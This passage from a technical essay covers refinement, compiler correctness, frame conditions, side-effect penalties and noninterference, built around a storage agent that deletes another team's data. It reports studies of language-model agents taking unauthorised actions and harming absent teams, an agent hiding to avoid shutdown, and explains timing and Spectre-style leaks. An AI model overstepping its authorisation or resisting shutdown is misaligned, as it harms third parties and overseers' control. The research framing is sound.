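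If s copies at most 5 GB, its only counterpart is the same run with no evict, so s is in O(H). If s copies more than 5 GB, one of its counterparts contains an evict, so s is not in O(H). The obligation "no evict" therefore becomes "copy at most 5 GB", which someone can check by adding up file sizes. The plan that tidies both files copies 3 + 4 = 7 GB and fails. A plan that tidies only f2 copies 4 GB and passes, and the store then holds 5 + 4 = 9 GB.

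| Relation between abstract and concrete runs | What "copy before delete" guarantees | What someone must prove to obtain "no evict" |
|---|---|---|
| Total | nothing | impossible |
| Erases evict | copy before delete, with evict anywhere | impossible |
| Allows evict only if the run copies more than 5 GB | copy before delete, with evict only in runs that copy more than 5 GB | the plan copies at most 5 GB |
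| The same for a 20 GB store, with a limit of 15 GB | copy before delete, with evict only in runs that copy more than 15 GB | the plan copies at most 15 GB |

The extra information makes correctness harder to prove. With the erasing relation, the proof only has to show that Q performs the four actions in order. With the size-aware relation, it must also show that the store deletes data only when the agent copies more than 5 GB, which depends on the store's capacity and how much data it already holds. If the other team had 7 GB in the store, copying f2 alone would bring the total to 11 GB and cause an evict. No abstract run that copies only 4 GB is a counterpart of that concrete run, so the correctness claim would be false and meeting the obligation would prove nothing.

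Timing also matters. Q's store evicts to make room before it accepts f2, when the agent has copied only 3 GB. A run that stops immediately after the evict has no counterpart, since the abstract run so far hasn't passed 5 GB. The extended account by Abate and colleagues handles this with a version of correctness for safety properties. For each initial part of a concrete run, it requires only that some continuation has a counterpart among the traces of W. Here, continuing with copy(f2, 4), delete(f2) gives a run that has one. This version is equivalent to the statement about obligations when H is a safety property, as "no evict" is.

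### Adversarial environments

So far W has been a complete program running by itself. Most programs run alongside others, some of which may be hostile. Abate and colleagues therefore consider a partial program P linked with an environment, which they call a context. P robustly satisfies a property if it satisfies that property in every environment.

A compiled program may meet environments that no source program could create. Machine code written by hand can jump into the middle of a function, for example. Ordinary correctness does not cover this case, so they replace it with a stronger condition:

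for every P, every concrete environment and every trace t that P↓ produces in it, there are an abstract environment and a trace s with s ~ t such that P produces s in that abstract environment.

Some attacker at the source level could already have made the source program do anything that an attacker can make the compiled program do, up to the relation. The mappings G and O and the equivalence theorem stay the same, except that "robustly satisfies" replaces "satisfies" throughout the theorem. But the proof about the source program now has to hold in every source environment, which takes much more work.

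The abstract environment may differ for each t. This is enough for properties of single runs, since one run is enough to violate them. Other requirements compare several runs, as noninterference does whether or not the observer measures execution time. To preserve all requirements on sets of runs, Abate and colleagues ask for a single abstract environment that accounts for everything the concrete environment can do.

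Suppose that in the folder example the agent tidies only f1, and another program can also write to the shared store. The agent copies 3 GB, which is under its limit of 5 GB. If the other program adds 4 GB, the total is 5 + 4 + 3 = 12 GB and the store evicts something. If abstract environments can't write to the store, none of them can account for this run, and the stronger condition fails. If they can write to it, "copy at most 5 GB" has to count everyone's copying, and the agent's program can't meet that obligation in every environment, because an environment could copy 6 GB by itself. In both cases, the agent can't guarantee by its own behaviour that nothing is evicted. The store itself could solve the problem by giving each user a fixed quota, with the quotas adding up to at most 10 GB.

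A theorem about hostile environments may also guarantee little about events missing from the abstraction. In their example with the extra output event, Abate and colleagues prove that a compiler that leaves programs unchanged meets the stronger condition relative to the erasing relation. They build the abstract environment by deleting the extra outputs from the concrete one. The theorem is correct, but it allows the environment to write to the hard drive at any time.

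Building the abstract environment, which researchers call back-translation, is usually the hard part. *Nanopass Back-Translation of Call-Return Trees for Mechanized Secure Compilation Proofs* (*Nanopass Back-Translation*, 2025) favours building it from the trace instead of from the environment's code. Working from the code does not seem possible when the languages are very different, for example when only the source language has structured control flow. *SECOMP* (2024), on compiling C programs divided into compartments, first adds information such as changes to memory to the machine-level trace, so that the rest of the construction does not depend on the machine's semantics.

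Other work has changed what the framework covers. *MSWasm* (2022) relates individual events, such as reads, writes and allocations, to show that compilation preserves memory safety. *Secure Composition of Robust and Optimising Compilers* (2023) uses the obligation mapping to define robust preservation for compilers whose source and target languages have different kinds of trace. *Computationally Bounded Robust Compilation and Universally Composable Security* (2024) extends robust compilation to attackers with limited computing power, which matters for cryptography because an attacker with unlimited power could try every key. In the setting this paper builds on, events are also labelled by whether they came from the program or its environment.

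### Accounting for events with no abstract counterpart

The erasing relation permits every concrete event that has no abstract name. A more recent approach permits such an event only if the proof establishes ownership of whatever the event changes. *Preserving Separation Logic Specifications through Compilation* (Abate, Liotati and colleagues, 2026) uses separation logic, in which a proof about a program must establish ownership of each piece of memory that the program reads or writes.

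The running example is the instruction x := x + 1. If the proof owns x and x has the value n, the instruction changes x to n + 1 and leaves any variable y that somebody else owns unchanged. Ordinary compiler correctness does not give this kind of guarantee for the compiled code, because it does not explicitly connect source variables and their ownership to memory cells and registers.

The compiled code loads x from its memory cell into a register, puts 1 into a second register, adds the two and stores the result. The source program has no registers, so its state doesn't change while the compiled code uses them, much like the stuttering steps in a refinement proof. But the proof must start with ownership of both registers and track their contents. The theorem guarantees that the memory cell for x ends up holding n + 1 and that every separately owned memory cell keeps its value. Abate, Liotati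 and colleagues prove this for a small imperative language and an assembly-like target. They warn that an arbitrary source assertion may not have a counterpart in the target.

By the same principle, a proof about Q could match evict with no abstract step only if the proof owned the data that the store deletes. Those 2 GB belong to the other team, so the proof would fail at evict.

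## Effects that a specification does not mention

The folder rule requires copying to come before deletion and mentions nothing else. On the open reading, anything the specification does not mention may change, while on the closed reading, nothing else may change.

### Open and closed readings

Suppose the state description consists of four facts: whether f1 and f2 are each in the folder, and whether each has a copy. The open reading of copy(f2) requires only that f2 has a copy afterwards, while the closed reading also requires the other three facts to stay the same.

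Let w be the amount of data the other team has in the shared store. During the run of Q, w falls from 5 GB to 3 GB. The open reading permits this whether or not the state description includes w. The closed reading forbids it only if the description includes w, and w is not one of the four facts there. So Q passes on both readings, but it would fail on the closed one if w were added to the description.

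Lamport's specifications are open in that they leave unmentioned variables free. Hoare's alphabets describe only part of a real machine, although they look closed.

A closed reading also has to cover the time between actions. In the run of Q, the store deletes the old data just before copy(f2), in a separate, unnamed event, so the rule "copy(f2) changes nothing else" would not forbid the deletion. The rule "w changes only through a named action" would forbid it, but is too strict, because the other team would break it by adding a file to its own data.

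The same ambiguity affects reward functions, which give an agent a score to maximise. *Conservative Agency* (Turner, Hadfield-Menell and Tadepalli, 2019) quotes a 2016 warning by Dario Amodei and colleagues that an objective covering one aspect of the environment may "implicitly express indifference" to the rest. An agent might then cause major disruption for a tiny gain on its task. If Q ran slightly faster than P, an agent rewarded only for speed would choose Q.

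Recent language-model agents often take actions that nobody authorised. *Task Success Is Not Enough* (2026) reports tests of 11 models on 201 tasks involving email, calendars and tickets. An automatic check of each run's record looked for task completion and unauthorised actions, such as writing to the wrong object. It found unauthorised actions in 15.2% of the 2,211 runs. The rate was 38.8% on tasks with an ambiguity trap and averaged 8.4% on the others. Every task contained a trap, so these figures don't estimate how common unauthorised actions are in ordinary use. But the rates differed by a factor of 4.7 between models that completed similar shares of their tasks, so a high completion rate is weak evidence that an agent avoids unauthorised actions.

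### Frame conditions

A frame condition states what an action leaves unchanged. The name comes from the frame problem, which John McCarthy and Patrick Hayes described in 1969. To prove that one person could start a telephone conversation with another, they had to assume that someone who has a telephone still has it after looking up a number. With n actions and m facts, they might need mn such assumptions. The folder has four actions and four facts, so there are 16 pairs. Each action can change only one fact, so the other 12 pairs need frame conditions. Adding w to the description requires four more.

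Krakovna, Orseau and colleagues (2018) note in *Penalizing side effects using stepwise relative reachability* that the problem of side effects is related to the frame problem. But a safety engineer needs to establish that most things stay the same, whereas McCarthy and Hayes needed to assume it. Someone who assumes that the agent's copying leaves w unchanged will conclude that the other team's data are safe, which is false of Q. If leaving w unchanged is instead a requirement that has to be proved, the proof for Q fails, as it should.

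Some programming languages replace the long list of frame conditions with a single "modifies" clause. In Dafny, this clause lists the objects that a method may change, and the language's built-in verifier rejects the method if it might change any other existing object. *The Helpful Agent Problem* (Choudhury, Sarker and Zilberstein, 2026) reports that when language-model agents shared files, their favours to each other often harmed an absent team. It then defines a similar limit, under which an agent may write only to the resources that its current task needs. For an agent's tools, such a limit is only as reliable as the tool maker's account of their effects, and according to *Small agents should know what their tools do* (2026), the effect labels in the Model Context Protocol, an interface between agents and tools, are only advisory.

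Separation logic, in which a proof must own the memory that a program uses, gets the same result from a single rule. Write {pre} c {post} for the claim that, if pre holds, the command c runs without touching any existing memory that pre does not cover, and post holds if c finishes. The frame rule is:

from {pre} c {post}, infer {pre ∗ F} c {post ∗ F}.

The symbol ∗ means that the two statements hold for separate parts of memory. The rule also requires that c not assign to any variable mentioned in F.

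Suppose command c changes memory cell 10 from 3 to 4, and F states that cell 11 holds 8. By the frame rule, cell 11 still holds 8 after c runs, without further proof. The rule would be unsound with an ordinary "and" in place of ∗, because a and b could then be two names for the same cell. A command that changed a would also change b, and could make a statement about b false.

F can only describe memory that the model contains. If the model includes the shared store and records who owns each part, the proof for Q fails at the deletion, as before. If the model includes only the folder and the agent's own copies, no choice of F can describe the other team's data, so the frame rule does not protect that data.

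### Refinement with stated exceptions

Once the frame condition has made the proof for Q fail, the engineers may not be free to fix the problem. The store may belong to another department, or the customer may refuse to change the specification. In *Engineering and theoretical underpinnings of retrenchment*, Banach, Poppleton and colleagues (2007) describe retrenchment, which is refinement with stated exceptions. It lets the engineers keep both the store and the specification and record where the two conflict.

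In their example, an abstract buffer holds any quantity of numbers and a concrete one holds at most ten. If the concrete buffer has no "put" step when it is full, it still refines the abstract one, because a refinement may do less. But the engineers may want "put" to respond in every case. If a full buffer then discards the new number, the abstract buffer contains eleven numbers and the concrete one ten, so they no longer match.

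Let G be the relation between matching abstract and concrete states. For each operation that the two systems share, retrenchment adds a "within" relation, which limits the cases that the claim covers, and a "concedes" relation, which describes the permitted exceptions. The engineers then have to prove:

if G and "within" hold before a concrete step, some abstract step of the same operation ends with G or "concedes" true.

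The concession for "put" on a full buffer is that the concrete buffer held ten items, reported FULL and entered an overflow state, while the abstract buffer gained the new item. Retrenchment, which Banach and colleagues describe as "like refinement except round the edges", reduces to refinement when there are no concessions and the inputs and outputs match.

This suits finite resources such as the shared store. Let the abstract state include w, and let the specification require copying to leave w at 5 GB. Treat the store's deletion as part of the write. After copy(f1), the store holds 8 GB and G still holds. For copy(f2), the engineers add the concession "if the store is short of space, it discards the shortfall from its oldest data". The shortfall is 2 GB, and the proof now succeeds. The other team still loses its data, but the loss is on paper, where the team can read it beforehand and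 object. (The correctness relation for CakeML, under which a compiled program may stop for lack of memory, also makes a single exception for a finite resource.)

The exception also affects later steps. The obligation for each step assumes that G holds before it, but G no longer holds after the concession, so the obligations imply nothing about delete(f2). Banach and colleagues show a similar break in the buffer example. After an overflow, the concrete buffer resets itself to empty, and the abstract buffer has no matching operation. The correspondence between the two runs stops there and starts again from an empty buffer. Anyone who relies on copy-before-delete would therefore need a separate argument for the steps after each exception.

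Retrenchment also depends heavily on what the engineers choose to write. If "within" is always false, there is nothing to prove, and Banach and colleagues call the result trivial. The obligation covers only operations that both systems have, so if the engineers modelled the store's deletion as a separate concrete operation with no abstract counterpart, it would need no concession. Banach and colleagues therefore insist that people who know the application check what a retrenchment leaves out as carefully as what it covers.

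### Penalties on change

Frame conditions and concessions both require somebody to think of the effect beforehand. Researchers in reinforcement learning, where an agent learns by trial and error to maximise a reward, looked for a general penalty on change that would not need a list. In the scheme of Krakovna and colleagues, an agent that takes action a in state s and arrives in state s′ receives

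r(s, a) − β · d(s′; b).

Here r is the task reward, b is a baseline state, d measures how far s′ deviates from b, and β sets the strength of the penalty.

Their measure is relative reachability. Let reach(x; y) be a number from 0 to 1 for how easily the agent can get from state x to state y. It is 1 if the agent is already there and 0 if it can never get there. With N states in total,

d(s′; b) = (1/N) Σₓ max(reach(b; x) − reach(s′; x), 0).

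This is the average loss of reachability over all states. An older measure depended only on whether the agent could return to state b, so the penalty for breaking one vase was the same as for breaking a hundred.

Attainable utility preservation, the method of Turner and colleagues, replaces reachable states with auxiliary goals. Let vᵢ(s, a) be the most reward that the agent can expect under auxiliary goal i if it takes action a now, and let ∅ be the action of doing nothing. In one version, the agent receives

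r(s, a) − λ · Σᵢ |vᵢ(s, a) − vᵢ(s, ∅)| / Σᵢ vᵢ(s, ∅).

The denominator makes the penalty independent of the units of the auxiliary rewards. The review *Low impact agency* (2023) treats both measures as weighted sums of differences in value. It also covers a "future tasks" variant, which rewards an agent for keeping later tasks achievable and is equivalent to relative reachability when the outcomes of actions are certain.

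Attainable utility preservation penalises gains as well as losses because it uses absolute values. Turner and colleagues justify this with the example of an agent that predicts people will shut it down if it does nothing. Hiding from them would increase its ability to achieve almost any goal, so a penalty on losses alone would not discourage hiding. Krakovna and colleagues reply that penalising gains can also discourage desirable changes.

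### The penalty for one copy

Suppose the agent has copied f1 to the shared store and now has to copy f2. A state records whether f2 has a copy and whether the other team's oldest 2 GB still exist, so there are four states. The agent can copy f2 to its own disk, copy it to the store (which destroys the old data), remove its copy, or do nothing. The value of reach(x; y) is 1 if the agent can get from x to y at all, and 0 otherwise.

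Before the copy, the agent can reach all four states. If it copies f2 to its own disk, it can still reach all four, so the penalty is 0. If it copies f2 to the store, it can never again reach the two states in which the old data exist, so the penalty is 2/4 = 0.5. With a reward of 1 for copying f2 and β = 3, copying to its own disk scores 1 and copying to the store scores 1 − 1.5 = −0.5, so the agent uses its own disk.

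The result depends on the state description and the baseline. In the last two rows of the table, the other team has arranged to delete the same 2 GB itself that evening, and the comparison takes place afterwards.

| Facts in the state description | Baseline | Do nothing | Copy to own disk | Copy to store |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Copy of f2, old data | doing nothing | 0 | 0 | 0.5 |
| Copy of f2 only | doing nothing | 0 | 0 | 0 |
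| Copy of f2, old data (team deletes them that evening) | doing nothing | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Copy of f2, old data (team deletes them that evening) | starting state | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.5 |

In the second row, the agent can undo every change that the description records, so it receives no penalty for destroying the data. In the third, the data would have been gone by evening anyway, so the agent receives no penalty for destroying them in the afternoon, when the other team may still need them. In the fourth, the agent receives a penalty for the other team's decision to delete the data, and it could avoid this by preventing the deletion.

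Early experiments produced the behaviour in the last row. Krakovna and colleagues trained agents on small grids. In one, a conveyor belt carried a dish of sushi towards a hungry person. With the starting state as the baseline, agents with relative reachability or attainable utility penalties took the dish off the belt, because eating it is irreversible. Comparing with a world in which the agent had never acted prevented this, but in several versions an agent collected a reward for saving a vase from the end of a belt and then put it back to break. The best results came from comparing each action with doing nothing at that step and counting delayed effects. But Krakovna and colleagues point out that a driver who does nothing on a winding road will crash, so a driving agent with this baseline would not be penalised for spilling coffee in the car.

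The choice of auxiliary goals matters too. For the same decision, let v be 1 if the agent can still achieve a goal and 0 if it cannot. If the only auxiliary goal is "the old data exist", copying to the store has a penalty of |0 − 1| / 1 = 1. With λ = 1.5, it scores 1 − 1.5 = −0.5, which is worse than the 0 for doing nothing. Adding a second goal, "f2 has a copy", which the agent can achieve either way, raises the denominator to 2 and lowers the penalty to 0.5, so copying to the store scores 1 − 0.75 = 0.25. If the agent's own disk is full, adding this harmless goal makes destroying the old data score better than doing nothing.

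Turner and colleagues found that as few as five random auxiliary goals were enough to produce cautious behaviour in their grids. But a random goal is still a function of the state description. If the description omits the old data, each goal has the same value whether or not the data exist, so adding more goals does not help.

*Foundations of a Time-Consistent Counterfactual Actuarial Runtime for Autonomous AI Agents* (Chen, 2026) applies a similar comparison to individual actions of deployed agents. It proposes that an agent pay a toll before each action with outside effects. The toll is the risk of taking the action minus the risk of taking a safe default, such as saving a draft instead of sending an email. The contract fixes the default in advance, so the operator cannot choose the one that makes the toll smallest.

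Chen also proves that, under certain assumptions, splitting an action into smaller ones does not reduce the total toll. For example, suppose the toll depends on the total amount copied to the store, with no toll for the first 5 GB and a toll of 1 for each further gigabyte. Copying f1 adds 0 and then copying f2 adds 2, and any other way of dividing the 7 GB also gives a total of 2. But if the agent copies the files in two sessions with separate totals, the toll is zero. The contract therefore has to specify which actions count together. It also has to specify which outside systems matter, because an action that affects only systems missing from the contract has no toll. Chen's paper is theoretical and leaves testing to companion work.

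### Counting other agents' losses

The penalties proposed by Krakovna and colleagues and by Turner and colleagues measure what the acting agent could still do. They include the other team's loss only because the agent can no longer reach a state in which the data exist. An alternative is to measure the team's loss directly.

*Towards Empathic Deep Q-Learning* (2019) describes an early method that projects some of the agent's own kinds of reward onto others. The agent doesn't need to know their reward functions, but the method assumes that what is good or bad for the agent is good or bad for them. A storage agent that gains nothing from old files would assign no value to the other team's archive.

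Alizadeh Alamdari, Klassen and colleagues (2021), in *Be Considerate*, instead give the agent a probability distribution over value functions, each of which assigns a number to how well things could go for others from a given state. One of their formulas counts losses but gives no credit for improvements. When the agent finishes in state s′, having started in s₀, its final reward is

α₁ · r₁ + γ · α₂ · Σ P(V) · min(V(s′), V(s₀)).

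Here r₁ is the agent's own reward for the last step, P(V) is the probability of value function V, and γ is the discount factor. The "caring coefficients" α₁ and α₂ weight the agent's own reward and other people's prospects.

For the folder, let r₁ be the space freed in gigabytes, and let the only V be the amount of data that the other team still has. Set γ and α₁ to 1. With α₂ = 1, P scores 7 + 5 = 12 and Q scores 7 + 3 = 10, so the agent prefers P. If P is unavailable, the agent runs Q, because doing nothing scores only 0 + 5 = 5. The agent prefers doing nothing to Q only when α₂ exceeds 3.5, because losing 2 GB of the other team's data then outweighs freeing 7 GB. Somebody has to choose α₂, and the two teams would probably choose different values.

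Alizadeh Alamdari and colleagues also give formulas that use the worst case among the possible value functions, or the expected result for whichever agent would be worst off. The second kind could protect a small team whose loss would barely affect a sum across agents. They note that the formula above may still let an agent do harm and then just enough good to make up for it. If V measured only the quantity of the other team's data, the agent could destroy 2 GB of research data and replace it with 2 GB of anything else.

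All these value functions also depend on the state description. If that description omits the shared store, P and Q end in the same state, and every V gives them the same value. The agent may also be unable to see whose data the store will delete. *Avoiding Negative Side Effects due to Incomplete Knowledge of AI Systems* (2020) lists side effects in partially observable settings and in multi-agent settings among the open problems.

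### When forbidding other changes forbids too much

Even P fills space on the agent's disk, wears the disk slightly and warms the processor, though nobody mentioned these effects. If the state description included everything, a strict closed reading would forbid every program. Krakovna and colleagues make this objection to hard constraints with the example of an omelette. An agent that must never make its starting state unreachable cannot break eggs, even if someone wants an omelette.

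A modifies clause lists the permitted changes, so a cook making an omelette may change the eggs but not a vase in the way. This works when people know what changes a task needs. For cases in which they don't, Krakovna and colleagues penalize side effects. Breaking the eggs is worth the penalty because the omelette brings a large reward, but walking through the vase isn't, because it saves only a few seconds.

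But a penalty allows any harm for a large enough reward, and its strength is hard to set. In the experiments of Turner and colleagues, an agent with λ above 1 never reached its goal, because reaching it ended the agent's ability to pursue any auxiliary goal. They suggest that designers may be able to lower λ until the agent does something useful. That is reasonable when there is a harmless way to do the task. However, if the agent's own disk is full and "the old data exist" is the only auxiliary goal, copying f2 to the store scores 1 − λ. As the designer lowers λ from 1.5, the agent does nothing until λ falls below 1, and then its first useful action destroys the other team's data.

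In *Calibrating Conservatism for Scalable Oversight*, Overman and Bayati (2026) keep the form of the penalty but use scores from language models. They adjust λ after each outcome to hold the rate of violations near a chosen target. This adjustment depends on someone noticing the violations, and a person who checks only the folder would miss the other team's loss.

Counting losses to others avoids part of the objection, since nobody minds a slightly warmer processor. Alizadeh Alamdari and colleagues quote Amodei and colleagues as saying that there is no need to avoid a side effect that everyone likes. This reply requires some knowledge of what other people value, which is fairly easy to get for the shared store because most teams want to keep their data. The folder's owner could forbid deleting other people's data outright, list the space that the agent may fill, and apply a small penalty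 to any other change to the store.

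## Side channels and information-flow guarantees

An agent can stay within all of these limits and still leak information. Suppose it copies only f1 to the shared store. The store has room, so nobody loses data. But the other team can see the free space fall from 5 GB to 2 GB and work out that f1 is 3 GB, which the folder's owner may have wanted to keep private. The free space is a side channel, a physical or timing effect outside the specified outputs from which an observer can learn something.

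Noninterference is the requirement that secret inputs make no difference to what a given observer sees. Researchers use the word for a whole family of definitions. Van der Meyden and Zhang (2008), in *A Comparison of Semantic Models for Noninterference*, state the classic one for deterministic systems with two users, High and Low. Take any sequence of actions α, and let purge(α) be what remains after deleting High's actions. Low must see the same thing after either sequence:

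obs(α) = obs(purge(α)).

If the agent is High and the other team is Low, the copy violates this, because Low sees 2 GB free with the copy and 5 GB without it.

Even when a specification satisfies noninterference, the finished system may leak secret information. The specification may leave a choice open, and the implementation may make that choice depend on the secret. An observer may also see something the specification doesn't describe, such as how long a run takes.

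### The refinement paradox

Let h be a hidden bit and v a visible one, and let :∈ mean "choose any member of". Consider this two-line program:

h :∈ {0, 1}
v :∈ {0, 1}

Line one picks a secret bit h, and line two publishes an arbitrary bit v. If the two choices are independent, someone who sees v learns nothing about h. But an implementer may replace the second line with v := 0 or v := h, since each publishes a bit that the specification allows. The specification permits four final pairs (v, h), and the version with v := h produces two of them, (0, 0) and (1, 1). That version is therefore a refinement with the same alphabet, even though it publishes the secret.

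The same thing can happen in the folder if the specification lets the agent tidy the two files in either order. An agent that always starts with the salary file obeys the copy-before-delete rule in every run, but anyone who can see the order learns which file contains the salaries.

This is the refinement paradox. *How to brew-up a refinement ordering* (Morgan, 2009) gives an even simpler form, in which a refinement may replace a secret that can have two values with one that can have only one, so it is no longer secret. *A probabilistic approach to information hiding* (McIver and Morgan) says that this isn't really a paradox, because refinement preserves only some properties, and secrecy, like speed, is not one of them.

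Refinement preserves safety properties because they concern one trace at a time, and a refinement adds no traces. Many information-flow requirements instead depend on which traces exist together. For example, we might require of the two-line program that both values of h remain possible whichever v appears. The specification meets this requirement, but the refinement removes the pair v = 0, h = 1, so an observer who sees v = 0 can now rule out h = 1.

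### Noninterference that survives refinement

A hyperproperty is a requirement on a whole set of traces. It is subset-closed if every subset of a set that satisfies it also satisfies it. Refinement with an unchanged alphabet can only remove traces, so it preserves every subset-closed hyperproperty.

The version of noninterference that Abate and colleagues use requires any two runs with the same public inputs to have the same public outputs. It is subset-closed because a violation consists of two runs that are both present, and removing runs can't create such a pair.

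But this version avoids the paradox by rejecting the specification. The two-line program has no public inputs, and v may be 0 or 1, so two of its runs already differ in their public output, which the definition forbids.

McIver and Morgan reach the same verdict by measuring leaks in bits. They use entropy, which for a probability distribution p is

−Σ p(x) · log₂ p(x).

A program's insecurity is the largest possible fall in Low's uncertainty about the secret h, over all starting distributions and all ways of settling the program's free choices. Uncertainty is measured as entropy, so if h has eight values that Low considers equally likely, it is log₂ 8 = 3 bits. Suppose Low's variable l has four values. The program h := (h + 1) mod 8 only shuffles the values of h and leaks 0 bits, while l := h mod 2 leaks 1 bit. A free choice of l leaks 2 bits, because an implementer could use the four values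 of l to encode two bits of h.

They also report Bill Roscoe's proposal to base noninterference on determinism, which leaves the implementer no choices to misuse. That is safe, but designers leave choices open for good reasons. For example, the folder's owner doesn't care which file goes first, so an implementer could start with the smaller one. The order would then reveal which file is smaller, but perhaps the owner wouldn't mind.

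### Repairs that keep free choices

*Preserving Information Flow Properties under Refinement* (Mantel, 2001) restricts the refinements a designer may make. In Mantel's example, a system has two visible events, here a and b, and one hidden event, h. Each may happen at most once, in any order. The designer then adds the rule that b may happen only after a or h. The rule only removes traces, but an observer who sees b without an earlier a now knows that h has happened.

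The original system satisfies a requirement known as the perfect security property, under which an observer can deduce neither that a hidden event has happened nor that it hasn't. One can prove it step by step, using an equivalence relation that groups states the observer can't tell apart. The proof needs two conditions:

- A hidden event always leads to a state equivalent to the one before it.
- Equivalent states allow the same visible events, and those events lead to equivalent states.

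The designer's rule breaks the second condition. The starting state and the state after h are equivalent, but b is possible only in the state after h.

Mantel's refinement operators take the original system, the steps the designer wants to remove and the equivalence relation. They adjust the removal so that both conditions still hold, either by removing more steps or by keeping some that the designer wanted to remove. In the example, they could forbid b after h as well, so that b always has to wait for a, or they could still allow b at the start. Mantel proves that his operators preserve both the perfect security property and ordinary safety properties, so designers don't have to repeat the security proof after each design decision.

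Morgan instead changes the definition of refinement. His definition keeps track of the shadow, which is the set of values of h that an attacker who has watched the run must still consider possible. A program I refines a program S when, for every final triple (v, h, Hᵢ) that I can produce, S can produce a triple (v, h, Hₛ) with

Hₛ ⊆ Hᵢ.

The implementation may leave the attacker more ignorant than the specification does, but never less.

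In the two-line program, the specification always ends with the shadow {0, 1}. With v := h, the final triples are (0, 0, {0}) and (1, 1, {1}). Since {0, 1} is not a subset of {0} or {1}, v := h is not a secure refinement. With v := 0, the shadow remains {0, 1}, so this replacement is acceptable.

Morgan's definition keeps v and h in the triple because a program can be part of a larger one. His first attempt compared only the visible results and the shadows. That version allowed h :∈ {0, 1} to refine h := 0, since the attacker knows less afterwards. But if v := h follows, the refined program can set v to 1, which the original never does.

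The definition also assumes that the attacker remembers every earlier value of v and sees which statement the program executes. If the program chose between the statements h := 0 and h := 1, instead of choosing h in one indivisible step, the attacker would see which statement ran and so know h. The shadow would already be {0} or {1}, and v := h would be an acceptable refinement because it would reveal nothing new. Morgan argues that the definition must give the attacker these powers to preserve the ordinary laws of refinement, such as being able to refine one part of a program without re-examining the rest.

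### An observer with a clock

None of these repairs helps against an observer who sees more than the specification describes. Abate and colleagues illustrate this with execution time. A source trace s records inputs and outputs, while a target trace (s, n) also records the execution time n. Their relation pairs s with (s, n) for every n, so a correct compiler may produce code of any speed.

Suppose a program prints "done" whatever its secret input is. Let s₁ and s₂ be its runs on two different secrets. They have the same public inputs and outputs, so the source program satisfies noninterference. If the compiled program takes 42 units of time on the first secret and 43 on the second, its runs are (s₁, 42) and (s₂, 43). Each matches a source run when time is ignored, so the compilation is correct. But if time counts as a public output, the compiled program violates noninterference because the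 two times differ.

The source program left no choice open here. Subset closure doesn't help, because the compiled runs contain a number that the source runs lack and so are not a subset of them. Proving more about the source program doesn't help either. Every source run has some counterparts that take 42 units and others that take 43, so the obligation on the source is impossible to meet, as it was for running out of memory.

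Abstract noninterference makes the observer's power an explicit parameter. It uses two functions. The function ρ gives what the observer can see of a run's outputs, and φ gives the part of the inputs that two runs must share before the definition compares them. A set of runs satisfies the property when, for any two runs t₁ and t₂ in it,

if φ(inputs of t₁) = φ(inputs of t₂), then ρ(outputs of t₁) = ρ(outputs of t₂).

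If φ and ρ both keep exactly the public part, this is ordinary noninterference. Changing ρ can change the verdict on the same program:

| What the observer sees | First secret | Second secret | Does the property hold? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Public output | "done" | "done" | yes |
| Public output and exact time | "done", 42 | "done", 43 | no |
| Public output and time to the nearest ten | "done", 40 | "done", 40 | yes |
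| Total time for 100 runs, to the nearest ten | 4,200 | 4,300 | no |

An observer with a poor clock can thus compensate by causing many runs on the same secret, so whoever picks ρ also has to consider repeated runs.

A specifier can permit a particular leak by changing φ. If φ keeps the size of f1 as well as the public inputs, the definition compares only runs in which f1 has the same size. The store's free space is then allowed to reveal the size of f1 but nothing else about the file.

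Abate and colleagues also calculate which security guarantee holds after compilation. Suppose every target trace corresponds to exactly one source trace, and the source program satisfies abstract noninterference for an observer ρ. Then the compiled program satisfies it for an observer who translates each target output back to the source and applies ρ. In the timing example, translating back means dropping the number n, so the result is timing-insensitive noninterference, which protects the secret from observers who can't measure time. Abate and colleagues prove a similar result for compilers that may do anything after undefined behaviour, where the secret is safe only from attackers who can't exploit that behaviour.

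### Constant-time programs and hardware contracts

To protect the secret from an attacker who can measure running time, the source description has to include whatever affects that time. In constant-time programming, which is common in cryptography, programmers treat a program as if it published the outcome of every branch and the address of every memory access. This record is called the program's leakage, and it must be the same for any two runs with the same public inputs. Some processors also take longer to divide certain numbers, so the leakage may have to include the numbers in a division. Despite the name, a constant-time program may take longer on a longer public input.

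A program that compares a guess with a secret four-digit PIN might stop at the first wrong digit. If the PIN is 7294, the guess 1111 fails after one comparison and 7111 fails after two. An attacker who can time the program precisely can therefore find the digits one at a time, in at most 40 guesses (10 per digit) instead of 10,000. A constant-time version always compares all four digits, combines the results without branching and reports only whether the whole guess was right. That answer still depends on the PIN, so the specification has to explicitly permit the program to reveal it.

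A compiler can reintroduce a secret-dependent branch that the programmer avoided. Suppose b is a secret bit and the programmer writes b·x + (1 − b)·y to select x or y without a branch. The compiler may replace this with "if b then x else y". Both versions compute the same result, so ordinary compiler correctness allows the change, but the leakage now includes b.

Preventing this requires an additional proof that if two source runs have the same leakage, the corresponding compiled runs do too. It is enough to show that the compiled leakage depends only on the source leakage. The compiler may then add, remove or reorder memory accesses, as long as the secret doesn't affect how it does so. A modified version of CompCert has a machine-checked proof that it preserves the constant-time property.

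The processor can still break the guarantee through speculative execution, in which it guesses the outcome of a branch and runs ahead. Suppose A is an array with n entries, a secret lies in memory beyond its end, and the program is:

if i < n, then read B[A[i]].

When i is at or above n, the program reads nothing, and its only leakage is that the test failed. But the processor may guess that the test will succeed and start reading early. It then reads the secret as A[i] and uses it to determine where to read in B. When the guess is wrong, the processor discards the results, but that part of B remains in the cache, a small fast memory for recently used data. An attacker who can time accesses to B can learn the secret by finding which part is fast. The Spectre attacks, published in 2018, work this way.

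A hardware contract states what a processor may reveal about a program's run. For each run it defines a contract trace, which might list the branch outcomes and memory addresses, including addresses that the processor reads after a wrong guess. The guarantee then has two parts:

- For the program, the same public inputs always give the same contract trace.
- For the processor, the same contract trace always gives the attacker the same view.

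Together they imply that the same public inputs give the attacker the same view, whatever the secret is. Programmers can prove their part without knowing how the processor works internally, and chip designers can prove theirs without knowing which programs will run.

The contract determines whether the processor or the programmer must prevent the leak. If the contract trace omits reads after wrong guesses, the program above passes, but a processor that speculates as described breaks the contract. If the trace includes those reads, the processor may comply, but the program fails because the address in B depends on the secret. The programmer can then add an instruction that makes the processor wait for the result of the test. A contract about caches and timing does not protect against someone who measures the processor's power use.

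### Topics inferred from encrypted chatbot traffic

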